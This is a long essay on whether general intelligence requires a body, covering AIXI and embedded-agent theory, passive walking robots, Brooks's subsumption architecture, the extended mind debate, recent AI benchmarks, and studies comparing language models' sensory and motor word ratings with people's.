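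Leike and Hutter call their bad reference machines unnatural, but they report that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They conclude that AIXI is only a relative theory of intelligence, because it is the most intelligent agent only by a measure that uses the same reference machine as AIXI does. Designers can reduce the problem by making the agent explore more. However, the best-known agent of this kind has to try actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous, which would be a serious drawback for any machine that can break.

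Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, takes this result as a sign of a much wider mistake. Descartes held that an immaterial mind acts on the body through the pineal gland. Bennett argues that AI researchers have put software in place of the mind and hardware in place of the body, a view he calls computational dualism. Software does nothing until a machine interprets it, and what it does depends on the interpreter. He concludes that a claim about the intelligence of software alone can only be subjective.

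Bennett's alternative treats thinking as part of the environment. He starts with the possible states of the world and describes any physical system, such as one particular computer, by the finite set of facts that can hold of it. A task is a set of inputs and the outputs that count as correct. Bennett's ideal learner prefers the "weakest" hypothesis, the one that rules out the fewest possibilities while still giving only correct outputs, whereas AIXI prefers the shortest. From this he derives an upper limit on intelligent behaviour, which he says no physical system could reach. He expects general AI to be "safer, but more limited" than theorists have supposed.

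Bennett is right that a program has no effects without a machine, and that a controller on a slow computer may drop a cup that the same controller on a fast one would catch. But Leike and Hutter's theorem doesn't support his conclusion about hardware. AIXI uses the reference machine in their proof to judge how simple a hypothesis is, so the reference machine determines what the agent believes at the start. It isn't the computer that runs AIXI. Changing the reference machine would change the software, but moving the same program to another computer that executed it correctly wouldn't change its answers. The claim about safety doesn't follow either, because an unreachable upper limit on all physical systems also applies to people, and we can't infer from it how far above people a machine could get.

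### Putting the agent inside its world

Describing an agent that is part of its own world is harder than it looks. Demski and Garrabrant show this with an agent that can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It knows its own program and looks for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 pays more than taking the $10, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. In logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first half is false, so if the agent takes the $5, the sentence "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true. The agent can work out that a proof of this sentence would lead it to take the $5, which would make the sentence true. By Löb's theorem, that is enough for it to prove the sentence, and given enough time it takes the $5. AIXI avoids this problem only because it treats its own actions as coming from outside the world.

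Wyeth and Hutter review several attempts to repair AIXI. One uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same oracle. It sometimes answers at random to avoid a contradiction. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used it to define a version of AIXI whose hypotheses include worlds with agents like itself. The longer a program runs, the more closely it can approximate this version. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the approach, but it still ignores the resources that computation uses.

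Another version, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It plans only one step ahead and relies on predictions of how it will act after that, whereas AIXI assumes that all its later choices will be perfect. Such an agent could at least consider that a dent in its computer might make it act badly.

Wyeth and Hutter's own proposal, joint AIXI, is the most direct. It treats the whole history of actions and observations as one sequence that a single program might have produced. They show that it can fail to learn a very simple environment, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. For some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes reliably certain that the next reward will match its action. The proof assumes an adversary picks the actions. A working joint AIXI would choose its own and might never produce such a sequence, so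 nobody knows whether it would fail in practice.

Wyeth and Hutter also show that joint AIXI can learn any deterministic environment if its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. It is not yet known whether something similar holds for environments that involve chance. The rescaling also removes the missing probability that Martin and colleagues interpret as the risk of death, so the agent could then represent its death only as an endless series of worthless observations.

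*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines self-prediction with reflective oracles. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent itself, and the agent predicts its own actions along with everything else. The oracle makes it possible for the true universe to be among the hypotheses even when that universe contains other agents of the same type. If the true universe is among them, the agent's predictions converge on the truth.

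The main benefit comes when similar agents interact. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. When two copies of one AI system play, an agent that regards itself as separate from its world will betray. The embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence of its copy's choice, and so cooperates. Causal decision theorists object that neither choice affects the other, so the argument for cooperating isn't settled. Meulemans and colleagues point out that current AI agents built on large predictive networks also use a single model to predict both actions and observations. In that respect they are closer to the embedded model than to AIXI.

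None of these repairs gives the agent anything like an animal's body. The copies in the prisoner's dilemma could be programs on two servers. A data centre that runs an AI system has all four of Demski and Garrabrant's marks. It is much smaller than the world and is made of ordinary matter. The system can reason about its own code and, if it has access, edit it. A flood or a power cut can change what the system computes without passing through an input channel. But the data centre doesn't have a body in Thompson and Cosmelli's sense, because technicians maintain it, and it has no skin, limbs or metabolism.

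AIXI's failures are therefore a good argument against one part of the idea of pure intelligence, that a mind could have no physical limits and be something the world can't affect. They don't show that a general intelligence must have needs. A data centre that overheats will stop working, as will an animal that starves, but unless an engineer has built one in, the data centre will have had no state like hunger to prompt it to act before then.

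## How a body and its surroundings do part of the thinking

Legg and Hutter's measure attributes everything an agent achieves to its rule for choosing actions. Defenders of embodied cognition think this is a mistake, because the agent's body and surroundings may do some of the work that the rule appears to do. Their best evidence comes from cases in which someone removed part of the computation and the behaviour persisted.

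### Legs that need no controller

A conventional walking robot calculates and controls the angle of every joint. *Passive Dynamic Walking* (McGeer, 1990) described a pair of mechanical legs with no motor, sensor or computer. McGeer started the machine by hand at the top of a ramp, and after a few steps it settled into a steady walk. On a slope of 2.5% it walked at 0.46 metres per second.

McGeer explained this steadiness with a wagon wheel that has lost its rim and rolls on the ends of its spokes. Whenever a spoke hits the ground, it stops the part of the hub's motion that points along the spoke, so the wheel slows down. Suppose all the weight is in the hub and the spokes are 0.6 radians (34 degrees) apart, about the angle between a person's legs at full stride. The wheel then keeps cos 0.6, or 82.5%, of its speed at each step. On level ground it soon stops. On a slope, gravity supplies the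 same amount of energy, G, at every step. If E is the wheel's energy of motion just after one collision, its energy just after the next is

$$E_{\text{next}} = 0.68\,(E + G)$$

because energy depends on the square of speed, and 0.825 squared is 0.68. The wheel settles at about E = 2.1G, where each collision removes exactly what the slope supplies. If someone pushes the wheel so that it goes too fast, the next collision removes more than G. If she slows it down a little, the next collision removes less. In both cases only about 2% of the disturbance is left after ten steps.

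The wheel gets this result from the angle between its spokes, whereas an engineer would normally use a sensor to measure the speed, a program to compare it with a target, and a motor to make up the difference.

To turn the wheel into a walker, McGeer kept two spokes as legs, gave them curved feet and joined them at the hip. While one leg rolls over its foot, the other swings forward like a pendulum in time to take the next step. People don't walk quite like this. McGeer stood on a ledge, let one leg dangle and timed its swing, which took about 1.4 seconds there and back. At that rate a purely passive step would take him about 0.9 seconds, but his real steps took 0.50 to 0.55, so his muscles must have been making the leg swing faster.

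McGeer compared his machine to the gliders that the Wright brothers mastered before they added an engine. *Efficient bipedal robots based on passive-dynamic walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) describes three robots that add the engine, using small power sources instead of gravity to walk on level floors. In the Cornell University robot, the landing of one foot triggers the other ankle to push off. The robot's program is 68 lines long, and its processor receives about 20 bits of information per step, less than it takes to store three typed letters. Only about seven of those bits concern the outside world.

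Collins and colleagues compared energy use by dividing the energy a walker uses by its weight times the distance it covers. The Cornell robot weighs about 125 newtons and uses 11 watts at 0.4 metres per second, which gives 11 / (125 × 0.4), or about 0.2. The figure for a walking person is also about 0.2. For Asimo, Honda's humanoid robot, they estimated 3.2. An earlier draft, *Powered bipedal robots based on unpowered walking toys* (2004), shows that they calculated the Asimo figure, rather than measuring it, from the robot's weight, speed and battery capacity, assuming that half an hour of walking empties the battery. It therefore includes the energy used by anything else the battery was running.

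The comparison also makes the Cornell robot look better than it was, because that robot could only walk forward, while Asimo could turn, climb stairs and avoid obstacles. Even at its best, the Cornell robot walked successfully on about 30% of attempts, and on average one of its parts broke on each day of testing. The robot from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used more than three times as much energy as Asimo by the same measure, with a score of 10.5, because it was a light, slow machine with a powerful computer on board. A well-shaped body saves energy in the legs, but computing can easily use up that saving. Twelve years later, Bhounsule (2017) found in *Control based on passive dynamic walking* that robots of this family were efficient but still poor at staying upright, coping with disturbances and doing more than one thing.

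The MIT robot is better evidence about learning. Its controller had 35 adjustable numbers. At each step the robot changed them slightly at random, measured whether its walking improved, and used the result to choose the next adjustment. It started with motor commands of zero, which made it move like its unpowered version, and it learned to walk on a level floor in about ten minutes, or 600 steps. Earlier attempts at learning to walk on two legs had needed either a prohibitive number of trials in simulation or a set of ready-made movements. The MIT designers had built a rough solution into the legs, so the program only had to find the corrections.

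Gupta and colleagues studied this effect on a much larger scale, in simulation, in *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution* (2021). They evolved a population of bodies. Each body had to learn to move from scratch, and those that learned best produced offspring with slightly different shapes. They then gave the evolved bodies untrained controllers and new tasks. Bodies that had evolved among hills and movable objects generally learned the new tasks better than those that had evolved on flat ground, and tended to be more stable and waste less energy.

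These results show that a controller's success can be due partly to the body it controls. The Cornell robot's 68-line controller would be useless in a body with different feet, and its builders tried several foot shapes before finding one that worked. But the tasks were all physical, so although good legs make walking easier to learn, the results don't show that they also help with learning algebra.

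### A robot without a map

Early AI robots built a model of the room, worked out a route in the model and then followed it. If somebody moved a chair, the model was wrong until the robot corrected it. In the 1980s, Brooks proposed in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* that a robot's control should instead be divided into layers, each of which produces a complete piece of behaviour. He built and debugged the simplest layer before adding another on top. He called this a subsumption architecture because a higher layer can take over, or subsume, what the layers below it do.

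A robot in an office might have three control layers, "avoid", "wander" and "explore". The avoid layer reads the distance sensors and steers away from anything close. With this layer alone, the robot stands still until somebody approaches, then backs away. The wander layer picks a new random direction every few seconds, so the robot roams while the avoid layer keeps it from hitting the furniture. The explore layer looks for open space in the distance and replaces the random direction with one toward that space.

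When a woman walks in front of the robot, the avoid layer turns it aside. The explore layer then steers for the open space again from wherever the robot has ended up, and doesn't need information about why it moved. The robot never stores the woman's position or predicts where she will go, because it can sense where she is.

Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, generalised from this design. He described an intelligent system as a set of activities that run in parallel and connect directly to the world, with few connections to each other. He reported that his robots worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. His critics took the title to mean that a robot needs no internal model of anything. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes his later answer that this criticism was "invalid". He had rejected the schemes of traditional AI, in which a robot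 keeps an objective inventory of separate objects and tracks each one over time.

A robot can use the world in place of a model only where it can sense the world. It can't sense what is behind a closed door, or what would happen to the glasses if it pulled the tablecloth. Brooks allowed for this in his plan, which had eight levels of competence. The fourth was to build a map and plan routes, and the highest were to make plans that change the world and to reason about how objects behave. The lower levels worked well, but the architecture proved hard to extend. Higher layers interfere with the inner workings of lower ones, so a small change to the robot could force its designers to rework the whole controller. There is no record of Herbert, a robot of this type designed to find and fetch drink cans, completing a run without a mistake.

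Brooks concluded that AI research should start from mobile robots. In *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, Oren Etzioni agreed for the sake of argument that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but he denied that this requires robots. An operating system or a large database is also a real environment, and experiments in it are much cheaper. An agent there can check whether a file exists without a model of the disk, just as Brooks's robot checks whether the way is clear. Coding agents of the 2020s routinely work this way. Etzioni's point seems right, and it means that Brooks's robots are better evidence for the value of constant contact with an environment than for the value of a physical body.

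### Turning the piece to see if it fits

In the video game Tetris, shapes made of four squares fall one at a time, and the player turns each shape and moves it sideways to fit the pile below. Experts turn the shapes more often than they need to, and some kinds of unnecessary turning and turning back become more common as players improve. Practice should make mistakes rarer, so this suggests that players don't turn shapes only to put them in place.

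Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, explain this by dividing actions according to their purpose. A pragmatic action brings the player closer to her goal. An epistemic action changes the world to make the mental part of the task easier, faster or more reliable. For example, a player who isn't sure whether an L-shape will fit can imagine it upside down, or she can press a key to rotate it and see.

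Turning the shape with a key is quicker than turning it in the head. Andy Clark and David Chalmers report the times from this research in *The Extended Mind* (1998). A quarter turn on the screen takes about 0.1 seconds, plus about 0.2 seconds to choose the button, whereas a quarter turn in the head takes about 1 second. The player saves around 0.7 seconds, which matters a good deal when the shape is falling. The extra turns may also help by showing her the shape in several positions. In *The Benefits of Epistemic Action Outweigh the Costs*, Maglio, Wenger and Copeland discuss the proposal that this primes her memory, so that she needs less mental rotation to find a place for the shape.

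Kirsh and Maglio's finding is the most persuasive evidence that the body and its surroundings contribute to thinking, because mental rotation is plainly thinking and people replaced it with a finger movement. But the finger matters only because it presses the key. A coding agent also performs an epistemic action when it runs a half-finished program to read the error message instead of trying to deduce the error.

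Whether acting on the world saves time also depends on how quickly a system can do the same work internally. People can turn a Tetris piece with a button faster than they can imagine it turned. A computer can rotate a shape in its memory in far less than a thousandth of a second, and would lose time if it waited for the screen, so a Tetris program may do better to rotate the pieces internally. So we can't conclude that every intelligent system would gain by moving some of its thinking outside, just because people do.

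### Is the help part of the thinking?

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa accept that people use their bodies and surroundings in these ways, but deny that this makes either one part of thinking. In their view, Clark and others infer without argument that something is part of a thinking process because it is connected to that process. They mock this inference with the example of a pencil that supposedly thinks two and two make four because a mathematician is holding it. On their account, the Tetris screen helps cause the player's thought, as coffee might, but the thinking takes place in her head.

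But Clark and Chalmers had a better reason than connection. They argued that we should call a process outside the head thinking if we would call it thinking inside the head. Their main example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to go to a museum, he looks up the address, where another person would remember it. Unlike a pencil in a mathematician's hand, the notebook counts because it does the job of memory, he always has it with him, and he trusts it without question.

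Adams and Aizawa reply that the notebook doesn't do the same job. They argue that marks on paper, unlike thoughts, mean something only because people give them a meaning, and that human memory has many quirks that no notebook shares. The disagreement is then about how closely two processes must match to count as doing the same job. Otto's notebook and a healthy memory are alike if we describe them coarsely, as "storing an address until it is needed", but very different if we describe them as a psychologist would. I doubt there is a fact about which description is correct.

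Under the coarse description, the collisions in McGeer's wheel do the job of a speed controller, so if a speed controller thinks, a wheel rolling down a hill does too. It is much more sensible to conclude that keeping a steady speed isn't thinking, whether a program or a set of spokes does it.

If Clark and Chalmers are nevertheless right about Otto and the Tetris player, then Otto's notebook and the player's screen are part of their thinking. But the notebook would count as part of Otto's thinking because of the job it does, and a file on a disk could do that job for a program. Clark and Chalmers's argument would therefore widen the boundaries of the mind without showing that a mind must have a body.

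### What systems without bodies can do

Some researchers make the much stronger claim that nothing without a body could be generally intelligent. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, grant that existing systems match people at many separate skills without a body, but they don't think general intelligence can emerge from such skills alone. Even an abstract plan depends on physical facts, since a route through a building is useless if the ceiling is too low for the robot or the floor too weak to hold it. Language leaves out most such facts. Someone who writes that pork belly can be eaten assumes that somebody will cook it. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, likewise attribute the present limits of chatbots to their lack of a body and their apparent lack of awareness.

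Turing's five fields for a "brain" without a body included mathematics, where such systems now look strongest. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of it. QbitAI reported in September 2026, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, missing one. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it hasn't released. According to The Next Web, many come with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

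METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures something closer to ordinary work. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. That length was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in 2026. METR warns that measurements beyond 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The tasks are done at a computer, and a model still fails half the time at its measured length.

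One type of system without a body now handles conversation, research mathematics and long programming jobs. This rules out a simple form of the claim that general intelligence needs a body, in which a system without one would remain limited to narrow tasks. It doesn't weaken Tan and Jaiswal's point about the physical world, because none of these tasks takes place there.

Results from robots have been much weaker. In October 2025 the company Andon Labs published *Butter-Bench*, a test in which language models steer a robot vacuum cleaner through the parts of a household errand, such as finding the butter and bringing it to the person who asked for it. The best model scored 40%, and people averaged 95%. Developers have since replaced all of those models, so the scores may be a poor guide to what current models could do with the same robot. *Towards General Embodied Intelligence* (Yuan, Huang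 and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to 2025, reports similar problems. Robots could navigate and handle objects, but often with rigid software written for one task, and language models trained only on text often struggled to turn instructions into movements.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it is fairly easy to make a computer perform like an adult on an intelligence test or at draughts, and very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Tan and Jaiswal give the more recent example of GPT-4, which passed the American bar exam. Most people could not do that, but billions find their way around and get food every day.

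Moravec's explanation was that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them extremely good at it, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. People find reasoning hard because they are bad at it, not because it requires more computation, so our sense of difficulty is a poor guide to what a machine will find difficult. McGeer's legs suggest another reason. An engineer who calculates every joint angle is solving a harder problem than an animal does, because the mechanics of the animal's limbs produce some of the movement without calculation.

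None of this shows what today's systems lack. The models in *Butter-Bench* did badly even with the use of a body, which counts against the simplest answer, that they lack one. A defender of embodiment can reply that the body came too late. A child has her body while she is learning, whereas these models learned from text and were given control of a robot vacuum cleaner afterwards. The MIT walker shows how much a suitable body can speed up learning, though only for walking.

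Another possibility is that the machines are too crude. This was true of the Cornell robot, which kept breaking. In other cases, an easy check is to have a person steer the same machine from a distance. Surgeons already sew up tissue with robotic arms they control from a console. If a robot can do a job when a person steers it but not when a program does, the motors aren't at fault. The errands in *Butter-Bench* needed no hands or fine control of the wheels, so weak hardware can't explain much of the gap there.

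I think a shortage of data explains more. People have written an enormous amount of text, including proofs, programs and legal arguments, but they don't write down the pressure on each fingertip as they button a shirt. A system that learns from records will therefore have plenty of material on mathematics and almost none on buttoning, whatever body it has.

If that is correct, bodies are important as a source of data, and a system can learn from data that another system collected, as when one robot's recordings are used to train another. Tan and Jaiswal point out that any explanation of why a banana is ripe enough to eat rests on people having eaten bananas of that colour. Their example fits this reading better than their own, because the eating was done by other people. Turing noticed the same thing about human learning in 1948 and, as Brooks explains, used the term "cultural search" for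 the way people learn from those around them. Brooks took this as a reason to build sociable robots, but a model trained on a library gets much of the benefit without social contact.

### Has general intelligence arrived?

In a February 2026 comment in Nature, Chen and colleagues consider the record a success. Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego describes how they sort the evidence into tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next requires gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few people ever make. Chen and colleagues argue that the best language models have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

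Besides the case of Stephen Hawking, they answer the claim that intelligence needs a body with two imaginary examples, a bodiless alien that talks to us by radio and a brain in a vat. They say people would call both intelligent. In the discussion at Daily Nous, Will Conner objected that these examples show only that we would call such beings intelligent, when the question is whether they would be *generally* intelligent. Imagining a clever alien without a body also doesn't show that there could be one. If general intelligence requires a body, the alien is impossible, however easily we picture it. The examples can show that "intelligent" doesn't mean "embodied", but the performance of real systems has to show whether general intelligence is possible without a body.

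The philosopher Tim Maudlin doubts that performance can show that a system is intelligent. He argues in the same discussion that a large enough table of stored answers could pass any typed test, yet nobody would call the table intelligent, so we need to know how a system gets its answers as well as whether they are right. This is a fair warning about test scores in general, but it doesn't support embodiment, since a table could also control a robot by listing a movement for every camera image. And because a table can contain only what somebody has already worked out, stored answers won't explain the new proofs from OpenAI's unreleased model if those proofs hold up.

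Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) report in *NeuroAI and Beyond* on a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers. They hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient, and note that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies. They prefer to define intelligence broadly, as behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a changing environment, and they see a continuous line of evolution from the octopus and the chimpanzee to people.

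The argument from agreed examples has the same weakness as Mitchell's evidence from human brains. Birds, bats and insects all flap their wings to fly, but an aeroplane doesn't, so a feature shared by all the familiar examples may not be necessary. The broad definition supports the conclusion more strongly, but only by counting survival as part of intelligence, and language models aren't designed to survive in the wild.

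Fellous and colleagues suggest that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, and that a body may be the key to the "actual" kind. This distinction could make the hypothesis impossible to disprove, because a critic can call each new success a simulation. It needs to rest on a difference that somebody could measure, and they do mention one. A person keeps learning all her life, while a language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed when people use it, and attempts to keep training it tend to damage what it learned earlier. That is a real limitation, but it isn't obvious that a body would remove it, since a robot with fixed weights would have it too.

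Their hypothesis also requires less than it seems to. By their definition, an embodied system can be "physical, biological, or simulated", but it must act on its own, sense and affect an environment, work within the physical constraints of some body, and keep its identity over time. Tan and Jaiswal also allow a virtual environment. A coding agent senses and affects its environment, but arguably it has no physical constraints or lasting identity. A simulated animal in a simulated forest could meet all four conditions, even though it would be a program running in a data centre.

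In 2019 Mitchell forecast that general AI was "many decades, if not centuries" away. If Chen and colleagues are right, that forecast proved wrong within seven years. Fellous and colleagues think language models have at most simulated general intelligence, in which case the forecast could still come true. But they also think engineers should start building embodied systems now. If a simulated body is enough, engineers can run thousands of copies of it at once and faster than real time, so the need for a body would be no reason to expect a wait of centuries.

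## Whether concepts depend on bodily experience

Systems without bodies can prove theorems and write programs, but some critics doubt that these systems know what their words mean, because they think concepts need a body. Psychologists have tested related claims on people for decades. Language models allow a new kind of test, because they learn the same words as people without the experiences that usually go with those words.

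### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) explained why a program's symbols might mean nothing to the program. He compared it to a person who knows no Chinese and has only a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads to more characters, and never to the things they stand for. Similarly, a program can store the rule that a horse is a large animal with hooves, and apply it correctly, but it is only relating one string to others, and their meaning is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

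An adult might eventually decipher the dictionary, as scholars have deciphered lost scripts, but only because she already speaks a language she has learned to connect with the world. A machine has no first language, so it could not decipher the dictionary this way.

Harnad's solution was to connect some of the words to the senses. A system would first learn to sort what it senses into categories, by picking out the features that members of each category share, and then attach names to those categories. In his example, a system that can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the description "a horse with stripes", and can then recognise a zebra when it sees one. Only a basic stock of words needs this direct grounding, because the rest can be defined using those words. The proposal requires eyes or a camera, but it isn't obvious that it requires hands, hunger or anything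 else in a body besides sensors.

Harnad was writing mainly about programs that handle symbols by explicit rules, but *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that a similar problem arises for language models trained only on text. The dictionary comparison fits these models less well, though, because a dictionary gives a word one short definition, while the training text may use it in millions of sentences. Those sentences come from recipes, weather reports and accident inquiries, so the way words are grouped in them partly reflects what occurs together in the world.

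*Understanding AI* (2024) argues on these grounds that language models already understand language, at least in an elementary sense. Harnad (2024) disagrees in *Language Writ Large*. ChatGPT's performance surprised him, and he suggests that regularities in language that emerge only at very large scale help explain it. But he holds that ChatGPT lacks direct sensorimotor grounding, the link between words and things that comes from sensing and acting on those things.

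### Concepts made out of experience

For Harnad, the senses give words their first connection to the world. Embodied theories of concepts give the body a larger role. In 1999, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou proposed that thinking about a thing partly re-creates the experience of perceiving it and acting on it. On this view, thinking about a hammer partly re-runs the brain states involved in seeing one, feeling its weight and swinging it.

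Abstract concepts are a difficulty, since nobody can see or touch justice. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson answered that people understand abstract matters through metaphors drawn from bodily experience. For example, we say that prices rise, and we have seen piles get higher as we add to them. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) describes how a person makes sense of "art" through a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. In the theories the paper reviews, such experiences are constitutive of the concept, meaning that they form part of what "art" means to that person as well as helping her learn the word.

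Metaphors such as "prices rose" are weak evidence on their own that concepts depend on bodily experience. A stockbroker can report that prices rose without thinking of height, and a language model uses the phrase correctly despite never having climbed or stacked anything. The metaphor may reflect how earlier speakers thought about prices and reveal very little about how anyone thinks about them now.

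In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) distinguishes strong and weak versions of embodied theories. The strong version holds that every concept consists partly of sensory experience or sensory representation, and the weak version holds that some concepts do. Concepts like "red" make the weak version easy to believe, but the strong version must also cover concepts like "two", which is much harder. Chalmers reports a consensus that human thought uses both sensory and non-sensory representations, and that for mathematics the evidence strongly favours the non-sensory kind. Only the strong version implies that a machine without senses would have no concepts at all.

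### Evidence from people

Much of the early support for embodied theories came from studies of the brain. Words for actions engage areas that control movement, as Chlapanis and colleagues note. But this activity could be a result of understanding the word rather than part of how people understand it, just as the word "lemon" can make a person's mouth water without saliva being part of its meaning. Brain injuries are better evidence because they show what happens when these areas are damaged. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, cite findings that damage to the motor cortex impairs the processing of action words. However, impairment short of complete loss is what we would expect if movement areas help with these words without being essential to them.

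The best-known behavioural evidence was the action-sentence compatibility effect, which Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported in 2002. Volunteers judged whether sentences made sense and answered by moving a hand toward or away from the body. They were faster when this movement matched the one in the sentence, for example when they pulled the hand back to accept "Open the drawer". Understanding the sentence seemed to have prepared the movement.

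In 2022 Richard Morey and colleagues published a preregistered replication run by many laboratories. None of the laboratories found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was close to zero. Glenberg and Kaschak took part, so a design biased against the effect is an unlikely explanation. The replication tested only one version of the task, and people might re-create movements in a way that doesn't alter the speed of their hands. Even so, embodied theories have lost one of their main supports, and those that predicted the effect should lose some credibility.

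Some theories hold that we recognise an action by silently imitating it with our own motor system. Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested this idea with people born without arms or hands, or with severely shortened arms. If the theories are right, these people should find it hard to recognise other people's hand movements. Despite some variation between individuals, they did about as well as everyone else. One reply is that many of them grip things with their feet, and might silently imitate hand movements with those. That would fit the results but would weaken the theory, because an observer's body would no longer have to resemble the body being watched.

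Blindness provides a similar test for the senses. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born with little or no sight represented colour concepts, and responded to them, much as sighted people do. A blind child can learn from conversation that ripe tomatoes are red and that orange is closer to red than to green. So language can teach a good deal about colour, though apparently not what it looks like.

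All of these people still have most of a body. Xu and colleagues point out that a blind person can draw on touch and on sensations from inside the body, which are related to visual knowledge. For instance, a blind person can feel the shape of a flower. Someone born without hands still sees, walks and eats. To find out what language alone can teach, researchers need a learner that has no other source of information.

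### What language models learn from text

Xu and colleagues used language models as that learner. They took 4,442 English words that people had rated in two large surveys and asked four models from OpenAI and Google to rate them on the same scales. Seven of the scales covered qualities not directly about sensing or moving, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is. Six measured how much people experience the thing through each sense, counting sensations from inside the body as a sense. The other five measured how much people experience it by moving a particular part of the body, such as the mouth or the legs.

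People disagree with each other about such ratings, so the researchers tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. The table counts the comparisons in which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Kind of feature | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Not directly about sensing or moving | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
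| Motor | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

Of the four models, only GPT-4 did as well as people on any feature that concerned the senses or movement. Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why movement is the hardest. One is that there are too few written descriptions of movement, and the other is that motor concepts depend more on having moved. Their results fit both explanations.

Xu and colleagues also tried to measure the effect of training on images. GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from pictures as well as text, unlike their predecessors GPT-3.5 and PaLM. If pictures were responsible for the newer models' better ratings, the improvement should be greatest on features that people's ratings tie closely to vision, such as how easy a thing is to imagine, and it was. How closely a feature was tied to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and about 26% of the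 variation in Gemini's over PaLM. They present this as a pilot analysis. The companies publish too little about how they train their models for anyone to separate the effect of pictures from that of other changes.

Those models date from 2023. Chlapanis and colleagues tested 21 more recent ones, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment the models rated 751 nouns on 14 features. The scores are correlations with people's ratings, where 1 means the two rise and fall exactly in step and 0 means they are unrelated. The six best models overall scored between 0.84 and 0.89 on sensory features, so most of the sensory gap that Xu and colleagues found has closed. The same six scored only 0.12 to 0.58 on movement.

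The low scores for movement are weaker evidence that concepts depend on bodily experience than they first appear. Only one of the 14 features concerned movement, and larger models weren't reliably better at it. Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model from Google, scored 0.69, while the far more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.12. Neither has a body, so a body can't explain the difference. The small model's score also shows that a system can match people's answers fairly well from recorded data alone. The larger models may interpret the question differently from people, since it is vague to ask whether one "relates" a word to self-motion.

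The newer results also show that a model can learn to rate sensory features well without pictures. Alibaba's Qwen3 comes in text-only versions and versions that also take pictures. With eight billion parameters, the text-only version scored 0.81 on sensory features and the picture version scored 0.30. With four billion, the scores were 0.32 and 0.19. The versions also differ in other parts of their training, so these gaps don't show that training on pictures hurts performance.

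A rating task specifies the features a model should consider. In a separate experiment, Chlapanis and colleagues instead gave the models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind for each. They sorted the answers into four groups: sensing and moving, emotions and inner states, social matters, and word associations. They then checked whether models and people used each group for the same words. No model's correlation with people's answers exceeded about 0.37, and the larger models did no better than the smaller ones. The models mentioned emotions much less than people do and relied more on associated words. Their answers were also more similar to each other's than to people's.

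Chlapanis and colleagues compare the 0.37 with a human ceiling of 0.97, which exaggerates the gap. The ceiling is their estimate of how well one panel's average answers would match another's, and a single person giving four answers per word would agree with a panel much less well. In a second experiment that included concrete words, the best model reached only 0.53 on those, against a ceiling of at least 0.92. This makes it less likely that the models have special trouble with abstract concepts, although the paper describes the gap as specific to them.

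The models seem to have the information they leave out, but they don't tend to include it as people do. When asked, they rated quite accurately how strongly a word is connected with emotion. Inside two Gemma models, the researchers also found patterns of activity that tracked people's ratings on most features, and strengthening one of these patterns made the model list more properties of the corresponding kind.

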